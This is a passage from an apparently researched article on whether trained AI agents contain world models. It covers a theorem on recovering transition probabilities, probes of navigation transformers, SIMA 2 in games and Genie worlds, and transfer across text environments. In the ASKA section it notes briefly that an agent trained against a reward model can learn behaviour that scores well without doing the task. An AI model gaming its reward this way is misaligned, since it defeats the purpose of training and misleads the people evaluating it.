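| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | Wait |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | Wait |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | Push |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | Push |

The agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35. The estimate isn't always exact, but a perfect agent's switching point is always within one of $mp$, so the error here could not exceed 0.05.

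An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose the worse side if that side's chance is at least half the better side's. It could therefore make either choice at thresholds of 6 and 7, but not at 5 or 8. It switches at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40. The theorem's formula gives a looser bound, guaranteeing only an error below about 0.15.

Precise guarantees require very deep goals. To guarantee an error below 0.01 with a perfect agent, the researcher needs 100 attempts, or a depth of 201. With $\delta = 0.5$, the formula gives 4,550 attempts and a depth of 9,101 for the same guarantee. Rare events can also disappear from the recovered model. If a push worked one time in a hundred, all 20 attempts would fail 82 per cent of the time, so a perfect agent would choose "at most 0" and the estimated probability would be zero.

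Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For comparison, each action had at most five possible outcomes, so their probabilities averaged at least 0.2. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Because these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their experience, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. It does not test whether a model-free agent would learn one.

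### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

Now suppose the agent only receives goals about the next step, such as being in the next room one step from now. It should push the door, because waiting never gets it through. It should do this whether the door opens 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability.

Richens and colleagues prove that transition probabilities cannot be inferred from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals, even one that pursues them perfectly. Their proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1. Immediate goals can only lead an agent to compare one action with another. Longer goals make it compare the chances of success and failure for the same action. Because those two chances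 add up to 1, the agent's choice gives information about their size.

### Simpler goals, random choices and hidden states

For 20 attempts, the composite goals in the original procedure list every possible order of successes and failures, which is over a million. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For example, one alternative could be to get through the door $r$ times in a row and the other to fail $s$ times in a row. The best chances of achieving these are $p^r$ and $(1-p)^s$, respectively.

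In the door example, a perfect agent chooses failing twice (probability 0.42) over getting through once (0.35), and getting through once over failing three times (0.27). These two choices place $p$ between 0.318 and 0.382. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original general formula. For a perfect agent, though, the original analysis already gives an error that shrinks as $1/n$.

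Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. If an agent tosses a coin to decide between two alternatives whose chances add up to 1, it succeeds half the time whatever those chances are, and its choices reveal nothing. Such an agent has a $\delta$ of at most one half, so the extension requires $\delta$ to be below that. The researcher then looks for the threshold at which the agent's more frequent first action changes. With $m$ attempts, the error is at most

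$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, a deterministic agent at the sticking door must switch at exactly 7, while one that randomises could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. Randomising raises the guaranteed limit on the error from 0.12 to 0.23.

The extension to hidden states seems more relevant to spatial awareness, since an agent with a camera never sees its whole environment. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can do as well as any other by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random. Since the goals have no time limit, random movement will eventually bring it to the door and make it push there as often as the goal requires, even if it can't tell that it has achieved the goal. The agent only needs to know which side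 of the offer is more likely to succeed.

An agent could therefore satisfy the extended theorem without any sense of position. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead of the true states. If every state looked the same, an agent with such goals would have no use for the transition probabilities. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

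### What kind of knowledge the theorem guarantees

The theorem shows that a researcher can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not how the agent stores them. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, though it contains no map. Richens and colleagues say that their result proves that a world model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it. Since a network's choices depend on its activity, the activity must contain the information too, but perhaps in a form that no linear probe could read.

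They argue that their procedure has an advantage over probes because it needs only the policy, whereas a probe might itself compute some of the information it appears to find in the agent. However, the researcher has to state each goal in terms of particular states and actions. The procedure therefore estimates probabilities only for states the researcher has already listed, and it can't show whether the agent divides up the world in the same way.

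Richens and colleagues also warn that using causal interventions to establish a world model risks circular reasoning. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edited representation already assumes that it has a causal model. The reasoning would be circular if researchers assumed the agent's response, but they measure it, and the agent can fail the test. The maze agent, for example, often failed to go to the location its edited cheese channels indicated.

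The theorem's main limitation for transfer is that it covers only a single environment. Zhu writes the transition probabilities as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, where $e$ is the environment. In another house, with other doors, both $e$ and the probabilities are different. The theorem also does not cover a thousand training houses treated as one environment, because it requires that the agent can reach every state from every other, and the agent cannot walk between houses.

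An agent may also need knowledge to adapt to a new environment that it doesn't need to pursue new goals in the old one. Richens and colleagues infer this by combining their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, in which agents that adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned its causal structure. Suppose a house has a bell that rings whenever the door opens. If the house never changes, an agent needs to know that the two happen together, but not which causes the other. If someone disconnects the bell, the agent needs to know which causes the other to predict whether the door will still open.

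The theorem does not cover the main agents discussed so far. The Sokoban agent has only one goal and can make mistakes that it can never undo, so the theorem does not explain the plans that researchers found in it. The theorem also does not explain the maps that researchers decoded from the blind navigation agents, which only had to reach one destination. XLand's agents had many goals, but each option in a goal was a set of conditions to meet at the same time, not in sequence.

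### Random walks and shortest paths

Two studies of transformers trained on routes show which kinds of training lead to a map that researchers can find. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) used four-by-four grids. Each square had a random two-letter name that changed from grid to grid, so a network could not memorise the names and had to work out the layout from a written route such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

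They trained one network to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second network received a walk that visited every square once and then had to give the shortest path between two squares. A third started as a copy of the second and continued training on the same task, but was given random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead.

In the random-walk network, a linear probe read a square's coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93 by the eighth of 12 layers, up from 0.15 in the first. The directions it used for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular, as on a map. In the shortest-path network, squares on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline had nearly identical representations. The study reports no untrained-network control for the probe, but the large rise between layers suggests that the network computes most of this structure.

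Baumgartner and colleagues then erased each network's activity for all the earlier direction words, one layer at a time. When the random-walk network had to complete loops of four to 12 steps, erasing the directions in the early layers reduced its accuracy to almost nothing, while erasing them at the eighth layer or later had no effect. They conclude that the network had by then combined the directions into a map. But it may instead have already worked out the answer, in which case it would no longer need the directions either. The other two networks depended on the direction words in every layer.

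The random-walk network predicted a valid next step 98.3 per cent of the time on five-by-five grids. On paths from one edge of the larger grid to the other, the shortest-path network succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time and its retrained copy 78 per cent, although the copy still relied on the direction words.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to whether their training data was exploratory or goal-directed. But the random-walk network learned to predict every step of its walks, while the other two were trained only on the final path, not the walk before it. That difference could also explain why only the random-walk network built a clear map. Training a network on shortest paths while also requiring it to predict every step of the preceding walk would help separate the two explanations.

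### Good maps and bad routes in Manhattan

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies networks that navigate one fixed map, the streets of Manhattan. Vafa and others trained these networks in 2024 to predict a taxi's turns from its origin, destination and previous turns. The street map they reconstructed from the networks' routes was full of impossible streets, so they concluded that the networks had not recovered the true map.

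Beckmann and colleagues found a very accurate map inside the network trained on random walks. They could decode the taxi's location with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. A linear readout of latitude and longitude reached an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network.

They also edited the network's activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for that intersection. Edits towards random intersections produced the same turn in 8 per cent of cases. The network therefore uses its encoded location to choose its turns.

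A separate part of the network's activity encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network's success in reaching the most distant destinations fell from 94 to 23 per cent. It still made legal turns more than 99 per cent of the time, so its ability to follow the streets is separate from its ability to head towards a destination.

The impossible streets arose mostly because the network misidentified the current intersection. It represents 4,516 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network sometimes represents it as a different one. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

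The table compares four networks. In the detour test, the researchers usually replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, as long as it could still reach its destination in time.

| Training routes and network | Intersections decoded | Next intersection read correctly | Rides without an illegal turn | Detour rides that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, medium | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
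| Shortest paths with noise, large | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

Random walks again led to far better maps, and the second and third networks are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. But the small random-walk network navigated better than the large one even though its map was no better, and edits to its encoded location changed its turns less reliably. Beckmann and colleagues say the small network navigated better because it lost track of its location about a third as often.

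This is consistent with the theorem that more capable agents must contain more accurate models. The theorem limits how inaccurate the model recovered from an agent's choices can be, and two agents can both be within that limit while the better navigator has the less accurate map. These networks also don't meet the theorem's conditions. Each ride has a single destination, which is a goal of depth 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that depth.

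The networks trained on shortest paths do not contradict the theorem either. They had poor maps, but they also failed almost every detour, so they were not the general agents it describes. The large random-walk network, by contrast, had a good map but behaved unreliably. Richens and colleagues allow for this, noting that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly, and that a probe might then succeed where their procedure fails. The 2024 reconstruction failed in much the same way, because it inferred the map from the network's choices, which on long rides were too unreliable to reveal what the network had learned.

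## SIMA 2 in game worlds and worlds generated by Genie

The Manhattan networks differed only in their size and the routes they trained on, so researchers could attribute the better maps to random walks. Attributing an ability to one part of training is much harder with SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind. It began as a Gemini model, already trained on large amounts of text and images, and then trained on recordings of human players and on rewards, across ten environments. If it navigates a game it has never played, any part of this training could be the reason.

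### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), a single agent that follows plain-language instructions in many games. It learned over 600 skills, such as turning left, climbing a ladder and opening a map, according to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's blog post announcing the next version. Its vision system was pre-trained, but it learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its training recordings.

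The new agent is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) first fine-tuned this model to imitate people. Most of the data was recorded play, with the screen images, the player's key presses and mouse movements, and a written instruction. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so each instruction came before the actions it described. The researchers mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to keep the model from losing its other abilities. They also had Gemini Pro, a larger model, add reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of good recordings to fit what happened in them.

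Reinforcement learning came next. Each task consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction, and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. Contractors explored the games and proposed most of the tasks, and the researchers dropped any that a person could not finish within the time limit. This stage used only the ten training environments, which were three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3.

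SIMA 2 writes out its actions as text, which a program turns into key presses and mouse movements. It sees the same screen as a human player and receives no hidden information from the game, so like the maze agent that saw nine squares, it never receives its coordinates from the simulator. But many games display a map or a marker, and SIMA 2's tasks include opening maps and placing waypoints on them, so it can sometimes read its position off the screen instead of keeping track of it.

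### Two games it had never played

In the training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players working under the same time limits. Some of those limits were as short as three seconds, which lowered the human scores.

The harder test was in two held-out games, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA, a Viking survival game, has been on sale only since June 2024, so Gemini had relatively little chance to learn about it from the internet. Minecraft, by contrast, is covered extensively online. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each in 15 random configurations. The researchers also recruited video game players who had never tried either game, gave them written instructions on the controls, and measured their first attempts.

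| Player | ASKA | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Mostly limited to basic tasks, such as opening the map | Completed 2 of the 50 kinds of task |
| SIMA 2 | More than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1 | More than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1; completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task |
| People new to the game | About 32% of attempts, on 25 tasks | About 19% of attempts, on 16 tasks |
| Gemini without game training | Not reported | Not reported |

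The figure of 26 out of 50 does not mean that SIMA 2 succeeded half the time. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a task to count, an agent with a 5 per cent chance on each attempt would complete the task with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

The SIMA Team think the agent's first performance in a new game approaches a person's, but warn against reading much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. The agents may have kept no record of where they had looked, or may only have planned their searches poorly.

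SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 had both encountered campfires in training, but campfires look different in ASKA. When researchers asked the agents to find one there, SIMA 1 struggled, while SIMA 2 looked around, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one. Google DeepMind's announcement makes the broader claim that SIMA 2 transfers learned concepts, for instance by applying its understanding of "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another.

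The agent's behaviour persisted when appearances changed, which is one requirement for a concept. But Gemini had very likely encountered photographs of campfires and texts about mining before it trained on any game, so the concept may not have come from playing games. The agent's running commentary is also weak evidence. SIMA 2 learned to produce it from text that another model wrote to fit finished recordings, and such text can sound right without describing what caused the actions.

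The same uncertainty affects a less formal test in The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool. With a person giving instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, climbing ledges and jumping over gaps. It had never used the tool before, but it worked out from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it should hold down the mouse button. This is a useful kind of generalisation, though it relies on reading the on-screen text.

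### Practising without human players

SIMA 2 was still far from perfect in ASKA, so the SIMA Team had it practise there without further human demonstrations. The full procedure has three parts, each based on a Gemini model:

1. A task setter looks at the current state of the game and proposes something the agent could probably achieve.
2. The agent tries to do it.
3. A reward model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score also depends on whether the agent went about the task directly, without unnecessary actions.

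The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can use the scores to assign more practice in whatever the agent does badly.

To measure improvement, the researchers first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or going closer to a rain collector. At the start, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. Eventually it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

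These scores are hard to trust because the reward model that guided the training also produced them. The SIMA Team had adjusted the model's instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but an agent trained on a reward model can learn behavior that scores well and has little to do with the task. A second experiment with the full procedure provides better evidence. A person guided the trained agent through the game's sequence of inventions, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether there is a shelter, so lenient scoring by the reward model cannot explain this result.

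The result still covers only ASKA, where the agent learned to recognise a rain collector and use an unfamiliar crafting menu. These skills may be useless in other environments.

### From generated cities to generated forests

A second experiment tested whether such practice carries over to different worlds. It used Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. The SIMA Team trained the agent in urban worlds and tested it in natural ones, with tasks that mostly involved navigation. In a typical training task, the agent had to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. In one test task, it had to reach a red mushroom.

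After practising in the cities, SIMA 2 scored higher on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also outscored the original agent on most of the natural tasks, although it had not practised in any natural world.

The main text doesn't give the number of tasks in either group or the average gain on the natural ones, and both matter. If practice had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, there would be a 17 per cent chance that at least seven of ten test tasks improved, but less than a 1 per cent chance that at least 28 of 40 did. Improvement on 70 per cent of tasks would therefore be convincing with 40 tasks but not with ten. Gains of the same size can also mean different things, since a rise from 45 to 70 turns a failure into a success, while a rise from 60 to 85 may only mean that the agent took a tidier route.

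If the improvement is real, something other than the appearance of lollipops carried over from city streets to forests, but it need not have been spatial. SIMA 2 had previously trained only in simulators and video games, so the cities also gave it practice with Genie's controls and how its scenes respond to them. These were the same in all the natural worlds, much as held-out Procgen levels share the regularities of their generator. The agent may also have learned to make fewer unnecessary movements, which the reward model would have rewarded in any scene.

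Two more experiments could help explain the improvement in the forests. One group of agents could practise in the cities on tasks that use the same controls but need no navigation, such as turning to face a named object. If they improved just as much in the forests, better navigation would not be the explanation. Another group could practise for the same amount of time in a single city, to show whether the variety of worlds made any difference.

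### Where the spatial ability comes from

SIMA 2's ability to get around in new places could come from Gemini's pre-training, the human recordings, reinforcement learning or the variety of training worlds. The paper includes some relevant comparisons, but none isolates the effect of any one of these factors on spatial ability.

The most direct evidence comes from a test of Gemini without any game training. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 per cent of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Pro model on 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts. The SIMA Team conclude that pre-training on language and images does not produce competence at acting in a virtual world, which has to be trained explicitly.

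This is a fair conclusion about acting, but it doesn't show where the knowledge of space came from. A model that can't time its mouse movements will fail to reach a door even if it knows exactly where the door is. Similarly, the key-finding agent's activity could contain the way home even though no output layer had been trained to act on it. One way to separate spatial knowledge from control would be to have unadapted Gemini issue simpler commands, such as "walk to the object on the left", and let an existing controller carry them out. If it then navigated ASKA about as well as SIMA 2, the game training would have taught SIMA 2 how to control its movements rather than where things are.

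Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 helps even less, because the performance gap combines the effects of four changes in SIMA 2: a different base model, one more training game, added reasoning data and a stage of reinforcement learning.

There is a separate before-and-after comparison for the reinforcement-learning stage, but it uses tests of code, mathematics and science. The table gives the agent's scores relative to the original Gemini model's.

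| Test | After imitation of human play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team describes these losses as minor, but losing a quarter of the mathematics score seems more than minor. The numbers measure how game training affected Gemini's existing abilities. The paper doesn't report the same comparison in ASKA or Minecraft, or on any of the existing spatial benchmarks for vision-language models.

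For language, the paper does isolate one source. All the game recordings had English instructions, yet SIMA 2 also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, and it chops down a tree when given an axe emoji and a tree emoji. Human play and reinforcement learning can't have taught it Mandarin, so that understanding must come from Gemini. Researchers could apply the same logic to space if they found a spatial skill that only one source could have taught. For example, they could remove all examples of retracing a route from both the human recordings and the reward tasks, and then ask the agent to go back the way it came.

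| Possible source | Closest comparison in the paper | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pre-training | Unadapted Gemini in the training environments | The same game training for a network without Gemini's pre-training |
| Human recordings | Gemini before and after all its game training | Unadapted Gemini against the agent that has only imitated people, both in ASKA and Minecraft |
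| Reinforcement learning | Scores before and after on code, mathematics and science | The agent before and after this stage, in ASKA and Minecraft |
| Variety of worlds | None | Agents trained on equal amounts of play from one, three and ten games |

Even the full set of comparisons would show only which training mattered, not whether the agent had acquired a concept. Reinforcement learning could raise scores in ASKA just by making the agent quicker at menus. The paper includes no probes of the network's activity or interventions on it, and the navigation tasks it lists, such as leaving a house or running to a starship, don't require a map.

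SIMA 2 may also not keep a lasting record of places, because it can draw on only a short stretch of recent experience. A longer one would slow its reactions. The SIMA Team partly make up for this by pairing it with Gemini Pro, which looks at the recent video at intervals, issues instructions and writes a summary for its own next turn. The pair could note in words that the campfire is behind the hut and find it again much later. The memory would then be a written note, and an experimenter could test whether the agents use it by changing "behind" to "in front of".

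### What a drifting world can teach

The places that world generators create don't stay the same, although they seem to offer agents unlimited variety. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the model creates its worlds frame by frame, at 24 frames a second, from the description, the user's actions and the frames it has already generated. It has no explicit three-dimensional model of the world, so if a user turns away from a tree and back again, the tree is still there only because the generator takes account of the earlier frames.

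They say this visual memory lasts up to a minute, or about 1,440 frames, and that worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes. But TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports from a later Google talk that scenes hold together for only about a minute before they break down.

Genie 4, which came out in October 2026, stays consistent for two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express. However, news.at's *Genie 4* notes that the company hasn't specified a maximum session length. Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, mentions "a few minutes of continuous interaction" and warns that details and the permanence of objects can drift over time. The drift is more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, and when the user moves through the scene. A navigation agent has to move through the scene, so the drift would affect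 the experience it learns from.

An agent should still be able to learn some spatial skills despite this. It needs only a few seconds of consistent video to learn how a view changes as it walks forward, how to approach an object, or how to go round an obstacle. A generator can also show it these things in a huge range of settings, which should make it less likely to rely on any one texture or colour. The gains in Genie 3's natural worlds, where the agent mostly had to find something and go to it, are what we would expect from practising such skills.

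Memory for places is different, as an invented example shows. An agent passed a fountain some time ago and now has to return to it. Walking to the remembered spot takes 10 seconds, and a fresh search takes 40. If the fountain is still there with probability $q$, relying on memory takes an average of

$$10 + 40(1-q) \text{ seconds}$$

because the agent has to search after all when the fountain has gone. Memory is therefore worth using only if $q$ is above 0.25. Suppose that $q$ starts at 1 and halves with every minute the fountain is out of view. Memory saves 30 seconds at first, 10 seconds after one minute and nothing after two. An agent trained in such worlds would have good reason to remember places for a minute or so and then to disregard what it remembers, and it might carry that habit into a real building, where fountains stay put.

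Drift also makes it harder to find out what an agent has learned. Researchers could compare the floor plans they decoded from blind navigation agents with the true layout because the simulator stored it. Genie 3 has no stored layout to train a probe on. Researchers could try to reconstruct one from the frames, but if the scene has drifted, the frames may not fit any single layout.

Unlike ordinary games, Genie 3 lets a user change the weather or introduce an object by typing a request, and Genie 4 allows such changes while the world is running. To test whether an agent's sense of place depends on how the world looks, an experimenter could turn day into night halfway through a task and see whether the agent still finds its way. But edits can cause drift, so the experimenter would have to check that the walls hadn't moved.

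Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page mentions SIMA only as an example of an agent that could learn new skills in its worlds in future, and reports no agent results. The Indian Express quotes Google DeepMind as seeing promise in "hybrid world models", which would combine pixel-level simulation with the structured reasoning of code and language models. If the structured part tracked where everything was, it could keep the fountain from vanishing and provide the true layout needed for a probe.

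### From generated worlds to robots

The SIMA Team suggest that skills learned in virtual worlds may eventually transfer to robots, and Google DeepMind's announcement calls SIMA 2 "a strong path toward application in robotics". Neither reports a test on a robot. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, was open-minded about the idea. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" and says that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

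The robotics demonstration on the Genie 4 page also takes place in simulation. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, breaks a task into steps and passes them to Genie 4 as captions, and Genie 4 generates video of a robot carrying them out. This may help with planning, but it doesn't show whether a real robot arm would move the same way. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports, citing Wikipedia, that the driverless-taxi company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator, but it gives no results for cars on the road.

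TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* raises the concern that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may get very good at problems that don't exist outside the simulation. Basing the simulation on a real place is one way to reduce that risk. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records a real task, reconstructs it as an interactive simulation, and varies the appearance, clutter, physics, camera position and arrangement of objects to produce thousands of versions. A robot's policy trains in these versions and then runs on the physical robot.

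World Labs, which develops this system and has an interest in the outcome, claims that policies trained entirely in simulation work on several kinds of robot and can run for hours. It also claims that the simulation predicts which policies will perform better on real robots and where they will fail. If independent tests confirmed these claims, they would be the strongest evidence so far that learning in generated worlds carries over to physical ones.

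The claim that the robots learn with "zero real-world training data" needs qualification, because the simulation they train in draws on recordings of the actual robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of the task. The robot also ends up doing the same task that the developers reconstructed. It has to cope with variation around that task, which is a much smaller step than SIMA 2's from Valheim to ASKA.

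One of World Labs' examples is a two-armed robot packing a box. If the camera's position and the arrangement of objects change, the robot has to judge where things are relative to its hands, because a memorised sequence of movements would fail. It probably doesn't need to remember anything out of view, since the box and its contents stay in front of it. A mobile robot that trained in generated buildings and then had to find its way back to a room in a real one would test memory for things out of view.

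## Language and vision-language models trained across several environments

The SIMA 2 paper does not compare agents trained on one game with agents trained on several. Smaller language models that act through text need little enough compute to be trained in one environment at a time, and two research groups did this in 2026. In their environments, the model reads a description of the situation, writes an action, then reads what happened. Because the models had already learned from large amounts of text, a good score in a new environment may come entirely from that earlier learning, so the informative figure is the change in a model's score from the start to the end of reinforcement learning.

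### Training in one environment and testing in the others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in four environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores across several rooms, and in SciWorld it does similar but harder tasks in a laboratory. The fourth environment is Sokoban with a single box.

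They used GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt counts for or against its actions depending on how it compares with the rest. If attempt $i$ out of $N$ earns a total reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, nothing distinguishes a better attempt from a worse one, so the model learns nothing from the task.

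This was a problem because the original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised its success rate in WebShop to 34.4 per cent, but its rate in SciWorld stayed near zero even after extensive training. Liu and colleagues therefore had the model imitate expert demonstrations in SciWorld, mixed with its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained four agents from this warmed-up model, each in a single environment for 150 steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the training environment in bold.

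| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warmed-up model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** | −2.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. They fell least after training in SciWorld or Sokoban and most after training in ALFWorld. The ALFWorld agent scored lowest in SciWorld, below even the agent trained on Sokoban's box-pushing puzzles, although ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar tasks. Any concept of rooms, containers and movable objects that the agent learned from ALFWorld's household chores should have helped it in SciWorld's laboratory.

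The agent trained on Sokoban also got worse in all the other environments, so Sokoban's good showing does not mean that it taught anything useful in the others. The model's grasp of the puzzle also depended on how the board was written down, more heavily than a general concept of layout should. Training produced no meaningful gains when the board was shown as a grid of symbols, the format used in earlier work. The model improved only when Liu and colleagues listed the coordinates of the walls, player, box and target.

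### Why some environments do less damage

Liu and colleagues explain the ranking by how much the agent has to read at each step and how much planning a task takes. They measure the first by the average number of characters per step and the second by the average number of steps the warmed-up model needed, counting each failure as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt |
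|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both description length and planning, while ALFWorld has short descriptions and WebShop needs little planning. But four environments are too few to test a two-factor explanation, and ALFWorld and SciWorld differ in planning by only 1.5 steps. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

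A simpler explanation is that agents forget more when they learn more. The ALFWorld agent gained 60.6 points in its own environment and the SciWorld agent only 20.2. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained 68.4 points. By their ranking, it still preserved other abilities better than the ALFWorld and WebShop agents. But in the underlying scores, its average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, the same as the WebShop agent's, and its success rate in SciWorld fell to 9.7 per cent, slightly below the ALFWorld agent's. The amount of learning therefore seems to account for part of the difference in forgetting.

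Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant text to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might mention that a wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. This usually helped. With the added text, the WebShop agent's success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8 per cent rather than 17.0, above the 21.9 per cent it started from. The researchers take this as causal evidence that richer descriptions preserve ability. If so, the ALFWorld agent should have benefited most, because ALFWorld's descriptions are by far the shortest. Instead, its average score in other environments rose by about one point, compared with more than four for the WebShop agent, whose descriptions were already long. The extra text may simply teach agents to ignore irrelevant details, which is useful but isn't a concept such as spatial awareness.

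The warm-up reduced losses in the environments it included but led to a loss in Sokoban, which it left out. ALFWorld training cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 30.5 per cent with it. The Sokoban score rose slightly without the warm-up, from 12.5 to 14.0 per cent, but fell from 14.1 to 9.8 per cent with it.

The other choice was whether the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. When the researchers turned this off, the warmed-up ALFWorld agent's score in WebShop fell from 30.5 to 1.0 per cent. The Sokoban agent without reasoning gained 60.7 points in its own game instead of 35.7, but did worse in all the other environments. A few scores showed the opposite, but overall, agents that acted without writing out their reasoning seem to have relied on patterns specific to their training environment.

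### Gains that are not spatial

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and got a more positive result. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving through a grid world). The table shows scores for the larger model, which has seven billion parameters.

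| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
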